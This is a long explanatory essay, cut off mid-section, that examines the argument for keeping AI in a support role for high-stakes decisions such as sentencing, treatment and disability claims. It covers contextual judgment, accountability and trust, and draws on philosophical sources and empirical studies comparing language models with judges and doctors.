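# Should AI only support high-stakes decisions? The argument from contextual judgment and moral accountability

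## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now estimate for judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend, suggest diagnoses to doctors and help employers sort job applicants. Many philosophers, professional bodies and lawmakers welcome this help but want to limit it. They believe AI may inform a decision that could deprive someone of their liberty, health, livelihood or life, but a person must make it. They argue that such decisions need judgment about the particular case, the trust of the people affected, and someone accountable for the result. Critics doubt that a hurried official approving a machine's output provides any of these, and they point to the people harmed when the machine would have made a better decision.

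Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School recently applied this view to medicine in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes at length. They accept that AI already matches or beats doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases and health records. Their claim is about the next step, which doctors call management and which involves choosing the tests, treatment and follow-up that fit a patient's goals and circumstances. They argue that management has no answer key because it means choosing which risks this patient should accept. Guidelines and trials lean towards the kinds of people researchers have studied, and real patients often have several illnesses at once, difficult social circumstances, or aims that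 the trials did not measure. A good doctor will therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

Parsons had already separated diagnosis from management in June 2026, in an article NDTV ran as *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*. He describes diagnosis as largely matching. Experienced doctors carry "illness scripts", mental sketches of how a disease looks, who tends to get it and how it progresses, and they fit the patient to a script. Language models do this well because they learn from medical literature full of the same patterns. Management requires the doctor to rank several reasonable options. Parsons gives the example of two men of 68 with identical biopsies, each with a slow-growing tumour confined to the prostate. Each can have surgery or radiation now and risk incontinence; the usual alternative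 for such tumours is to monitor them. The right course may still differ for each man.

Whether AI trails doctors at managing patients is in dispute. Parsons cites an April 2026 study in which o1, a model that OpenAI first released in 2024, reached 78% accuracy on complex published cases and outperformed experienced doctors on actual emergency patients. The researchers, whom JMIR places at Harvard and Stanford, also scored management plans, giving the model 89% and physicians 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the physician allenlimd objects to the marking scheme, which adds up points over 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that lists everything therefore collects most of the points, while a doctor who gives a short, focused answer cannot. If this objection is right, the 89% is poor evidence that AI manages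 patients better than doctors do, but it is no evidence that AI manages them worse. By the time the study appeared, o1 was also an old model.

Parsons and Rodman do not need to win that dispute, because they rest their case on ownership. They write that the clinician's enduring role is accountability, by which they mean "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They say this requires the clinician to still reason about the decision and to have a stake in its outcome. In their view, a doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and a doctor who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. These claims about how doctors behave may be false of many doctors. A stake can also distort a decision, as when a doctor who fears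 a lawsuit orders a biopsy the patient does not need. Still, Parsons and Rodman use the claim about ownership to argue that no gain in diagnostic accuracy would entitle AI to take over the decision.

### Four premises

Their case is about medicine, but its structure carries over to courts and public offices. In general form it has four premises.

Premise 1: Whoever makes a high-stakes decision should be able to judge the particular case, have the trust of those affected, and be morally accountable for the decision.

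Premise 2: AI systems cannot do all three.

Premise 3: A person with AI support can do all three.

Premise 4: What people lose by keeping AI in a support role does not outweigh what they gain.

Conclusion: A person should make high-stakes decisions, and AI should support that person.

The claim that AI cannot do all three things is easier to defend than the claim that a supported person can. The first requires finding only one thing that AI cannot do, while the second requires showing that a person can do all three under the conditions in which judges, doctors and officials actually work. The argument also assumes that AI support is worth having, because premise 4 compares a support role only with a larger role for AI, and not with a person deciding without AI. If support turned out to damage human judgment badly enough, the first two premises would count in favour of removing the AI.

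A critic of Premise 1 can reject its standard, arguing that people want the right sentence or treatment and that the qualities of whoever decides matter only as far as they help produce it. Another critic may accept the standard but deny that one individual has to meet it, since a hospital or court system might judge, earn trust and answer for decisions as a body. There is some evidence that patients do care who decides. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that patients in its focus groups consistently wanted medical decisions to remain a physician's responsibility, with AI as a tool under human control. "There has to be a physician behind it," one of them said. This shows what would win these patients' trust, but not whether they would give up much accuracy to keep a physician responsible, which is the harder question for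 the premise.

Replies to Premise 2 instead concern what AI systems can do and what the words "judge" and "answer" mean. Contextual judgment means seeing what matters in a particular case, including what no rule or record anticipated, and deciding accordingly. Some writers require more. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* (2026), drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, treats judgment as an act of reasoning for which the reasoner takes responsibility and which the reasoner must defend when others challenge it. On this account, language models predict text and take on no such commitments, so they do not judge, however good their output is. This makes the premise easy to defend, but because the definition of judgment now includes the duty to answer, a reader cannot tell which of the two the machine lacks. It is better to ask separately whether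 an AI system notices what matters in a case and whether it can answer for what it concludes. As evidence, the paper notes that models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often use passive constructions and vague wording that hide who is judging, but this is weak support because human doctors write their notes in the same way.

The objections to Premise 3 come mostly from people who have studied supported decisions in practice. Jia, Sharma and Habli, in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the standard model of AI support may reduce the clinician's role to a "sense check" on the machine while leaving the clinician legally accountable for the result. In an example from BMJ Future Health (2026), a doctor has the judgment that Premise 3 requires but also a strong motive not to use it. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges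 it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. An override, meaning a decision to depart from the AI's recommendation, requires the doctor to document and justify forgoing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor faces a claim.

Physicians in the prostate study made a related complaint. They accept that they remain responsible, but say they control neither how the systems are designed nor how they work. The same tension appears in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), where thirteen papers leave the clinician responsible and two observe that influence over the decision is spreading to vendors, developers and the people who design clinical workflows. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position.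 It reserves some tasks for therapists because those tasks carry responsibility, such as deciding whether a client's worsening is passing distress or requires a new treatment plan. But it holds that therapists should not bear sole responsibility when they are short of time, lack the authority to challenge the AI, or are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. None of this refutes Premise 3, but it suggests that the premise is true of some workplaces and false of others, so a defender has to specify the working conditions it requires.

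Critics can reject Premise 4 without denying anything about judgment or trust, by arguing that following it would cause too many errors and delays. A 2026 essay in *JAMA* in effect makes this argument when it predicts that AI alone will probably give better care in cognitive tasks than doctors working with AI (quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*). Professional bodies have mostly taken the other side, including the American Medical Association, whose *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* lists enduring responsibilities for physicians.

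The argument also depends heavily on the word "answer", which can mean giving reasons, paying compensation or facing discipline. An arrangement that secures one of these may not secure the others.

### What counts as a high-stakes decision

A high-stakes decision is one about a particular person that can gravely, and often irreversibly, affect their life, liberty, health or livelihood. Examples are a prison sentence, the choice of a cancer treatment and the refusal of a disability benefit. A central bank's decision to raise interest rates does not qualify because it is not about a particular person, even though it affects millions of livelihoods. A parking fine does not qualify because its effect on the person is not grave.

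High stakes alone do not show that a person must decide. The philosopher Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, points out that people already let AI systems trade stocks, rule on bank loans and drive cars. Trading and driving fall outside the definition above because neither is a decision about a particular person, even though driving can kill people. The loan is a counterexample, because a refusal can end someone's business, yet many people who would object to an automated prison sentence tolerate an automated refusal of credit. A defender of human decision-making therefore has to show that the person brings something to the decision that the machine does not.

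Kozlovski himself proposes that people keep for themselves what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices. Suppose that someone can become an accountant or a musician. Accountancy offers more security and music more artistic pleasure, and neither career seems better overall. They are not equally good either, because then any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, and an accounting job that paid another $500 a year need not be better than the life in music. Chang calls such options "on a par". More data would not help, because there is no right answer to find. The person chooses by committing to one kind of life, and that commitment creates a reason that did not exist before. Kozlovski grants that an algorithm could easily output a choice, but objects that a person who accepted it would have given up the power to shape their own life.

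The management decisions that Parsons and Rodman describe look much like this. But Kozlovski's reason protects the person whose life it is. When the choice is between a longer life and a more comfortable one, that person is the patient, and a doctor who commits on the patient's behalf takes away the same power a machine would. The case of a judge or an official is harder, since a defendant does not get to choose the sentence. Kozlovski does extend the idea to societies, which must choose, for example, between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most. Perhaps a judge makes such a commitment in the public's name. That would need its own defence, and hard choices by themselves show only that some human should decide, not which one.

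### Three cases

The argument fares differently in different settings, and three cases bring out the differences.

In the first case, a judge is sentencing a first offender who has a dependent child. An AI system has estimated the risk of reoffending from the offender's age, offence and record. Prison would keep the offender away from the public for a time and might put the child into care. The risk score doesn't account for the child because its designers built it to predict crime. Whatever the judge decides, the offender can expect to hear the reasons, and a higher court may review them.

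The second case is closest to Parsons and Rodman. A doctor must choose a treatment for a frail patient. The clinical trials enrolled fitter people and measured survival in months, but this patient would like to stay at home with a clear head, and would accept a shorter life for it. An AI system that follows the evidence will recommend the treatment that did best in the trials, unless somebody tells it what the patient wants. If somebody does, the argument for having the doctor decide must rest on more than the AI's lack of that information.

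The third case is an agency that rules on 100,000 disability claims a year. If an examiner spends two hours on each file, the agency needs 200,000 hours of work a year, or nearly 120 full-time examiners. At ten minutes a file, fewer than ten examiners could do the work, but it is hard to believe that they would seriously judge each case. If the error rate rises by one percentage point, 1,000 more people a year wrongly get a benefit or wrongly go without. Claimants also have an interest in consistency, since two people with the same impairment should not get different answers because different examiners handled their files. A rule that seems natural in the courtroom or at the bedside may seem expensive here, although each claim can be as serious for the claimant as the treatment decision is for the patient.

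### The ladder of roles

There are intermediate arrangements between an AI system that only looks things up and one that runs a benefits office by itself. We can picture them as a ladder with four rungs.

| Role of the AI | Sentencing | Treatment | Disability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Estimates the risk of reoffending | Summarises the trials and the patient's record | Gathers the medical evidence in the file |
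| Recommends | Proposes a sentence | Proposes a treatment | Proposes to grant or refuse |
| Decides unless a person objects | Its sentence stands unless the judge changes it | Its order goes through unless the doctor stops it | Its ruling goes out after a set period unless an official stops it |
| Decides alone | Passes sentence | Orders the treatment | Rules on the claim |

In a support role, AI supplies information or makes recommendations. The view that AI should only support high-stakes decisions bars it from the two roles with more authority. The permitted and barred roles differ in what happens when the human doesn't act. If an AI system recommends refusing a disability claim and the official does nothing, the claimant is unaffected, but if the system's decision takes effect unless somebody objects, the claimant loses the benefit.

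A sign-off is a person's formal approval of an AI recommendation, whether or not they examined it. If an official signs every recommendation without reading it, the system is in practice making the decisions, though the agency's rules still describe it as support.

Even at the lowest rung, where AI only supplies information, it can strongly influence a decision. *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, by the philosopher Dina Babushkina, describes AI as a plug that fits into a person's own decision-making and takes over part of the thinking. In her example, you must decide whether to adopt an animal you cannot see. A classifier with a high advertised success rate estimates from a photograph how likely the animal is to be a dog. You do not know that every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, and that the system learned to recognise wolves by the snow. The decision is entirely yours,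 but you have nothing else to base it on, and you may take home a wolf because it was photographed on grass.

Babushkina infers from this a duty to evaluate the reasons for believing an output before acting on it. She adds that people can still change a decision, unlike an action, for instance when new evidence arrives. This distinction reasonably explains the purpose of a support role, which is to give a person the chance to judge whether to believe the output in a particular case before acting. That chance is worth little if the person has neither the time nor the knowledge to use it.

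### A permanent or a provisional bar

People who would limit AI to supporting high-stakes decisions disagree, sometimes without noticing, about how long the limit should last. A provisional limit lasts until AI systems improve in some stated way, while a permanent one would remain however much they improved. Some of the papers in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that leave responsibility with the clinician give the provisional reason that present systems are not reliable or explainable enough. By contrast, *Beyond the Exam*, a proposal for governing medical AI, lists areas of clinical decision-making that must stay under human authority "regardless of demonstrated AI capability".

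Both positions appear in an early classic of the view, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose best-known version played a psychotherapist. He was alarmed that users believed the program was intelligent. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even reach "correct" ones in some cases. He says they should not be given such tasks because they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His objection therefore did not depend on the machines making mistakes. In 1972 he had already worried that nobody would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says", and that people would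 have no basis for challenging it.

Weizenbaum's book can be read as setting either a permanent or a provisional limit on computers, and later writers have read it both ways. "Always and necessarily" suggests a permanent limit. But the same passage, which Berry (2024) quotes at greater length in *Judging Computation*, ends by saying that people should keep work that calls for wisdom to themselves because they "do not now have any ways of making computers wise". The word "now" implies that this could change. Elsewhere in the book, Weizenbaum rules that out, writing that whatever intelligence computers attain, "now or in the future", must remain alien to genuine human problems (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*).

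Whether the four premises support a provisional or a permanent bar depends on why AI fails the standard. If it fails because it overlooks the child or the patient's wishes, the bar is provisional, since tests could one day show that it no longer overlooks them. If it fails because it has nothing to lose and cannot own what follows, greater accuracy doesn't fix that failure. Even then, the conclusion could still be overturned, because Premise 4 depends on weighing harms, and the harm of keeping AI in a supporting role grows with every case it would have decided better than the person did. A defender of a permanent bar has to hold that no gain in accuracy, however large, could outweigh the loss of a human decider. Parsons and Rodman make the weaker claim that ownership cannot pass to a machine.

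## Contextual judgment, and whether AI lacks it

A risk score that ignores an offender's child seems to lack judgment, and there are several possible reasons. The child may not be on record. The file may mention the child, but the sentencing rule may exclude such facts. Or the rule may allow them, leaving a choice between the public's safety and the child's home, which no single scale can measure.

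The phrase "contextual judgment" combines three abilities: noticing relevant facts outside the record, departing from a rule when it gives the wrong result, and choosing between values that can't be measured on a common scale. Someone can have one without the others. A good investigator may discover an important fact missing from the record and still apply the rule too rigidly. AI systems may be just as uneven, so each ability needs its own evidence.

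The classic account of departing from a rule is Aristotle's discussion of equity in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that laws have to be general, so some cases will not fit them, through no one's fault. The equitable judge then decides as the lawgiver would have, had he been present and known the facts. Aristotle compares this to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. On his account, a judge may depart from a rule only to serve the law's purpose, so simply liking the defendant does not justify a departure.

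In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this kind of uncertainty the "open texture" of rules. He argued that it arises because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Applying a rule in such cases involves choosing between values. Whoever decides about the toy car has to judge whether quiet in the park matters more than the children's fun.

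The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith sets a higher standard for judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). He uses "reckoning" for the calculation at which computers excel, and "judgment" for deliberation with an ethical commitment to getting the world itself right. A system can reckon with the entry "dependants: 1" without grasping that the defendant's sentence will affect a child. To judge, it would have to care whether its picture of the family was true, and give it up if it was not. Smith denies that present AI systems do this, though he does not claim that no machine ever could.

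### Facts outside the record

The standard example of a fact outside the record comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will make his weekly trip to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in its data.

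Meehl nevertheless thought that people should seldom act on such exceptions. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) he reviewed about twenty studies, and in all but one the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. In a 1957 article he explained that the broken leg is a special case because anyone can check that a leg is broken, and a broken leg almost always keeps a man at home. A clinician's impression that a patient is different is usually harder to check and a less reliable guide to what will happen.

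This is demanding. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an observer reverses it in 20. If the observer picks those 20 at random, the reversals will correct about 4 errors and spoil about 16 right answers, so accuracy will drop to about 68%. To keep accuracy at 80%, the observer has to find 10 of the formula's 20 errors in only 20 attempts.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the economists used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others, to estimate the judges' mistakes. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most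 of these overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to striking events, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

Some people do notice "broken legs", the unusual facts that a model doesn't account for. But if every judge can override the model freely, the overrides will mostly be errors by those who don't notice them. This is a problem for Premise 3, which holds that a person with AI support can judge the particular case.

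Evidence from child-welfare screening is more favourable to human judgment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, so they must have been forming some view of their own from the call and the family's history. Limiting AI to a support role is supposed to secure this independent judgment, though catching a miscalculated score is easier than improving on a correctly calculated one.

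A later paper, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023), presents a test of whether experts use information that a model lacks. The test pairs patients whose recorded features are the same or nearly so, then swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the record, the swap should make no difference to how well the decisions fit what later happened. It did make a difference for emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, which suggests that the doctors were using information the standard risk score leaves out. The score was still arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. A person can therefore have useful information and still make worse decisions than a model, if they use that information badly. The natural response is to add the doctor's information to the model rather than give the doctor the decision.

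Adding a fact such as the broken leg to a prediction has become much easier since Meehl's day. His formula had a fixed list of inputs, with no place for the leg. A user can now mention it to a language model in a sentence, and the model will very likely revise its prediction. Someone who knows about the leg still has to mention it, either because they think it matters or in answer to a question from the model.

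Contextual judgment also needs more than a thin written file. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings and images as well as text, and presents a system that establishes the facts before it proposes a judgment. Replacing the audio with a written description lowered the system's average score from about 81% to 57%. No other component affected the score half as much. The audio helped the system, just as a judge who hears a witness has an advantage over one who reads a summary. How much context an AI system picks up depends a good deal on the evidence people give it, and that can change.

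### When the rule misfires

The best-known experiments on AI and legal rules reuse tests that researchers had first given to real judges. In one such test, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had US federal judges decide an appeal in a war-crimes case, adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the case varied in whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. According to the summary in Bownds (2017), *Decision-making*, weak precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one.

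In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same four versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, the reverse of the result for the judges. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o into deciding more like a judge, even telling it to consider sympathy (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025), but none of this worked. They concluded that the model is a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rule and sets other considerations aside.

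Nancy Rapoport and her co-author, a federal judge, point out in a comment on the study that both received the same materials: a set of facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the study could not test noticing, since nobody could discover a fact that was not in the packet.

The second experiment used a case about which state's law should govern a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given the case to 61 federal judges, with 50 minutes to decide. In the hypothetical, the judges sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The choice mattered because one of those laws capped the damages. One of the two courts had to follow a rigid rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. The other had to follow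 a flexible standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on this case. The model reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges reportedly did so in 52% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did. The paper counts any departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may only be using the discretion it gives. They leave open whether the models' record makes them better or worse judges.

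Posner himself sees a possible weakness in it. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Models learn from published opinions, which he calls the "official story" of the law and which leave out much of what influences judges. On this reading, the model has learned only the rules, while experienced judges have also learned when the rules produce bad results. The comparison with students supports this less than it seems to, however, because people would hesitate to make students judges for their lack of experience and authority, whatever they thought about formalism.

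The opposite reading is that the judges' departures are the defect. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, reviews research that found implicit biases affect bail decisions, witness assessments, sentence severity and damages awards. When an appeal depends on a point of law, a defendant's likeable character should not change the answer. If it does, a less likeable defendant has a legitimate complaint. Peluso Lopes argues that AI systems have their own errors and biases, which are harder to detect and which spread further because one system may decide a great many cases, and she does not conclude that machines should take over.

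Aristotle's standard helps to decide between the two readings. It is hard to believe that a lawgiver who foresaw the war-crimes case would have made guilt depend on how sympathetically the file described the defendant. The judges therefore don't seem to have been exercising equity, although they did respond to something particular about him, as equity requires. The effect may come from a habit carried over from sentencing, where character lawfully matters.

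The car accident gives even less support to the idea that judges were correcting a bad rule. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 version reports that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap. A judge who always did so would be legally right about half the time, because the law without a cap applied in half the versions. A summary by the two researchers, published by Lutzi (2023), adds that the judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs but none towards the more sympathetic party, and that those who should have used the flexible standard tended to apply the old rigid rule instead. A general preference for plaintiffs is closer to a private rule than to judgment about a particular case. Judges who apply the rigid rule when the law provides a flexible standard are being more formalist than the law requires.

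So neither experiment shows much wisdom in the judges' departures from the law. The experiments also don't show that the models have equity, because the researchers defined the right answer as following the law in every case. Testing equity requires cases in which following the law produces an injustice.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran such a test in six experiments with short case descriptions, covering about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, in both their decisions and their reasoning, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models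 to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than people.

This is the best evidence for the premise, since the models could evidently recognise both considerations and still did not weigh one against the other. The instructions may be part of the explanation. Developers train models to do as they are told, so a model told to follow the law may treat that as settling the matter, whereas a judge knows from practice that following the law includes some room for mercy. But a court that used such a system would have to instruct it somehow, and if small differences in the instruction swing it from one extreme to the other, whoever writes the instruction will have a large influence on the court's decisions.

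The three models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models do better on *JusticeAxis*, though it is a different test. For each of its 128 cases, lawyers wrote out three judgments: the one the court gave, one that applies the statute and ignores the circumstances, and one that argues from unsupported grounds. Tu and colleagues then measured which judgment each model's decision was closest to in outcome and sentence.

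| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment | Exact sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 74.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% | 68.0% |

The four models made 53 errors in total, 39 of them by being too rigid. The lean towards formalism therefore persists in 2026, but in a small share of cases. Smaller open models, which anyone can download, mostly erred in the opposite direction and relied on grounds the record did not support, so formalism is not a fixed trait of language models.

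These figures probably overstate the models' ability. It is fairly easy to come closer to the court's decision than to two deliberately bad judgments, and the share of exactly correct sentences is a stricter measure. The cases were public and already decided, so a model may have read about some of them in training, even though the researchers changed the names and withheld the outcomes. Above all, the benchmark treats the court's decision as correct. If the court was too rigid, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as right. Still, a system that could only recite statutes would not match courts this often in cases where the same charge led to different outcomes in different circumstances.

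Some cases, like Hart's toy car, fall at the edge of a rule, where the law gives no plain answer. In his lecture, Posner gave the example of a federal appellate judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. GPT-5's perfect consistency on choice of law gives little assurance about such questions. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' readings of legal text could flip with small changes in how the question was phrased, and that they often disagreed with people's readings. A homeowner's claim might then depend on how a clerk phrased the prompt.

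Models do better at judging what is reasonable, a standard on which much of the law relies. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared human and model answers to 25 questions of this kind. The typical model answer usually fell within the range of human opinion, but model answers varied much less than human ones. The two sets of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, although only four of these differences were very large. A model that gives a sensible middle answer may be quite useful to a judge, but the judge could easily mistake its narrow range of answers for agreement among people.

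### Values with no common measure

Choosing who receives a scarce kidney can be what Ruth Chang calls a hard choice, between patients whose claims are "on a par". In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of patients who needed the same organ, using scenarios earlier researchers had put to people. In one set of 14 scenarios, the patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many family members depended on them. Each model went through the set 60 times.

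The models mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred patients with more dependants when nothing else differed, but departed from human choices when age and drinking differed too. This is another form of the problem in the sentencing case. These three models had the information about dependants and could count it in a patient's favour, but they did not give it the same weight as people did.

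The models' choices were also much more uniform than people's. About 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' choices. When given a way to avoid choosing, such as flipping a coin, the models rarely took it, while people did so more often.

The first of these comparisons is weaker than it looks because it compares a crowd of people with one model asked the same question many times. A crowd can be divided even if each person in it would give the same answer every time. The same caution applies to the tight clustering of answers about reasonableness, and to Katz and Zamir's finding that models vary less than people. Variation between judges is also no benefit to the person assigned the harsher one.

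The coin toss is better evidence, because a single person can ask for one. Somebody who says "I can't choose between these two" has noticed that the reasons don't settle the case. If a model always picks one patient, the doctor can't tell when this has happened and may take a near-tie for a clear result. Dickerson and colleagues add that a single dominant answer can hide reasonable disagreement and make a decision harder to contest. If every hospital used the same model for advice, the way it weighs a patient's drinking against their having dependants would become national policy without a vote.

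This does not show that people are better at the choice itself. If the values have no common measure, there may be no correct answer for a person or a machine to find. Posner said of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Having a human flip the coin does not make the choice any better. He wants someone to argue with afterwards, which has more to do with accountability for the decision than with seeing the case clearly.

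### How long the limit can last

The limit on what AI can notice is provisional, and in some places it has already begun to ease. A score with a fixed list of inputs will always miss a relevant fact outside that list, such as a broken leg. A system that can listen to a hearing and ask questions can pick up such facts, provided someone gives it that access and the affected person is willing to talk to it.

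It is less clear whether AI can depart from a rule when circumstances call for it. Results from two years are mixed. GPT-5 followed the law without exception, while its successor mostly matched what courts did after weighing the circumstances. Katz and Zamir designed their method so that others could apply it to later models. Anyone who defends the limit on the basis of their finding should be ready to give it up if a newer model learns to balance law and justice.

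The kidney study shows that such findings can change quickly. After a small amount of further training on human decisions, the models agreed with people more often and expressed more indecision, although they still did not match the human pattern of uncertainty. This change may not satisfy everyone, because a model trained to ask for a coin flip about as often as people do may only be imitating people who recognise a hard choice, rather than recognising one itself. Testing its outputs may not distinguish the two unless the imitation fails in unfamiliar cases.

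Smith's stricter notion of judgment would support a longer-lasting limit. On that view, a system could pass every test described so far and still only be reckoning, because it has no commitment to the world its answers are about. To justify a permanent bar, a defender would have to add a claim Smith does not make, that no machine could ever acquire that commitment. The requirement also excludes some people, since an examiner with ten minutes for each file may be attending to little beyond the form. And the objection that the machine does not care what happens to the child is about what the decider has at stake, as Parsons and Rodman's argument is from the start, rather than what the decider can see.

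Another risk is that people will lower the standard instead of waiting for machines to meet it. In an article reviewed in Jotwell, the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", in which a judge uses discretion in an individual proceeding, from "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures to a set of facts. They argue that the law's values develop together with its technology. Courts that rely on consistent machines may come to prize consistency, and an AI judge would then seem adequate because people had stopped expecting equity from any judge.

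Separating unusual claims from ordinary ones itself requires contextual judgment. If an agency with 100,000 claims uses AI to sort them, decide the ordinary ones and send the unusual ones to an examiner, a claimant whose case the rule did not foresee depends on the same AI judgment the agency has decided not to trust. A model that rarely flags uncertainty may never refer that claim to the examiner.

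## Trust, and how it differs from reliance

People often say they would not trust a machine to decide a prison sentence or choose a cancer treatment. Some mean only that the machine might get it wrong. Their objection is about how well AI judges, and good test results ought to reassure them. But several philosophers hold that no test result could make an AI system something people can trust, because trusting someone is more than expecting them to perform well.

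The usual starting point is *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the philosopher Annette Baier observes that people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They now rely on other shoppers' fear of the new security guards, whereas before the poisoning they relied on other people's goodwill. Baier thinks trust is this reliance on goodwill.

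The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier writes that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises most later writers for ignoring the phrase "or at least let down". The phrase matters in medicine, where a tired doctor who forgets what a patient asked for has hardly betrayed anyone, though the patient can fairly feel let down.

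Baier also explains that people take this risk because nobody can look after everything they care about alone. Whoever is well placed to look after your health is also well placed to damage it. When you trust someone with it, you leave them some discretion over how to look after it, but that discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it.

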